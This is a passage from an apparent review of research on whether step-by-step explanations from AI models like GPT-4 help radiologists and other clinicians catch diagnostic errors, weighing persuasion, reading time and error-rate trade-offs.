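When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with a plain answer. Reasoning protected them much better than the list did, but no better than a plain answer with almost no explanation. The comparison is imprecise because GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, or about 100 decisions. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, 94% still gave the same diagnosis, though they may have reached it independently.

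Some of the gain over the plain answer probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and 15 with a plain answer, and the extra correct case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 percentage points. After adjustment for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, clinicians' odds of a right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning. But step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice could make the most difference.

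GPT-4 alone also outscored every group of radiologists. When the model is more accurate than the doctors, any format that persuades them to agree with it will raise their accuracy, whether or not they check its reasoning. A study using a model that was right only half the time would be much better at showing whether doctors had checked the reasoning or had simply been persuaded.

The cases also differ from a radiologist's normal work. In the published example, the description already reports a mass behind the eye and many masses in the liver, and the reasoning mostly repeats these findings. A reader could check the reasoning against the written case without examining the scan. The experiment involved no real patients, and the team didn't assess the harm that wrong diagnoses could do.

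There is less evidence from other studies on whether clinicians catch errors. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists took about 2.5 minutes to report an abnormal film with the model's help and 5.5 minutes without it. In a survey, they trusted full reasoning more than labels alone. Greater trust helps patients only when the model is right, and a faster report may mean less checking. Ratings of explanations, including those in Yin and colleagues' ophthalmology study, don't measure clinicians' decisions either.

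Evidence from real patients is scarce. *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* (Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies that combined images with patient histories, and judged most to have a high risk of bias. Only one, a randomised trial of the eye-care model EyeFM with 668 patients, tested a model as a doctor's assistant. Doctors were more accurate with EyeFM than without it, but that comparison can't show how much of the gain, if any, came from written reasoning.

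### When a busy reader would catch a wrong step

Defenders of CoT prompting can argue that even wrong reasoning is useful because it exposes the error. This argument is stronger for the eye case than for the blood-cell case. Anyone who looks at the blood cell will see the granules that the reasoning text describes as absent, but a haematologist who looks at it would also reject the answer "lymphocyte" given without reasoning. In the eye case, the answer "laser therapy" doesn't reveal the suspected diagnosis, whereas an ophthalmologist who reads "angle-closure glaucoma" knows which feature to check. However, an ophthalmologist who accepts that the angle is narrow will find the rest of the argument reassuring.

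If CoT prompting lowers a model's accuracy, doctors must correct a larger share of its errors to end up with the same number of wrong decisions. Suppose a model is wrong in 20% of cases with direct answering, and doctors who see only the answer correct 30% of those errors. Then 14% of the final decisions will be wrong. If CoT prompting raises the model's error rate by 2 points to 22%, close to the average loss in *M3CoTBench*, doctors who see the reasoning must correct 36% of the errors to do equally well. If it raises the error rate by 6 points, the average in Wu and colleagues' tests, they must correct 46%. The calculation leaves out correct answers that doctors wrongly overturn.

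Checking the reasoning also takes time. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for its plain answers. At 240 words a minute, reading the extra text takes about half a minute per case, before the reader has compared any of the text with the image.

A reader who forms an opinion before seeing the model's output is probably harder to mislead, but may also gain less from it. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. In a *Radiology* study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much*, lists of diagnoses from GPT-4.1 helped less experienced readers more than experts. If the same is true of step-by-step reasoning, the readers who gain most from it may also be the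 least able to spot a false step.

If the model names the right location, a reader would need only seconds to check one sentence stating the decisive finding and where it is. Radiologists in Sharma and colleagues' study rated the models' localization out of five. GPT 5.2 averaged 4.20 on normal films but 3.42 on films with disease, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 4.07 and 2.96. MedGemma 1.5 scored higher on films with disease (4.62) than on normal films (4.03), so at least one model could usually direct a reader to the right part of an abnormal film.
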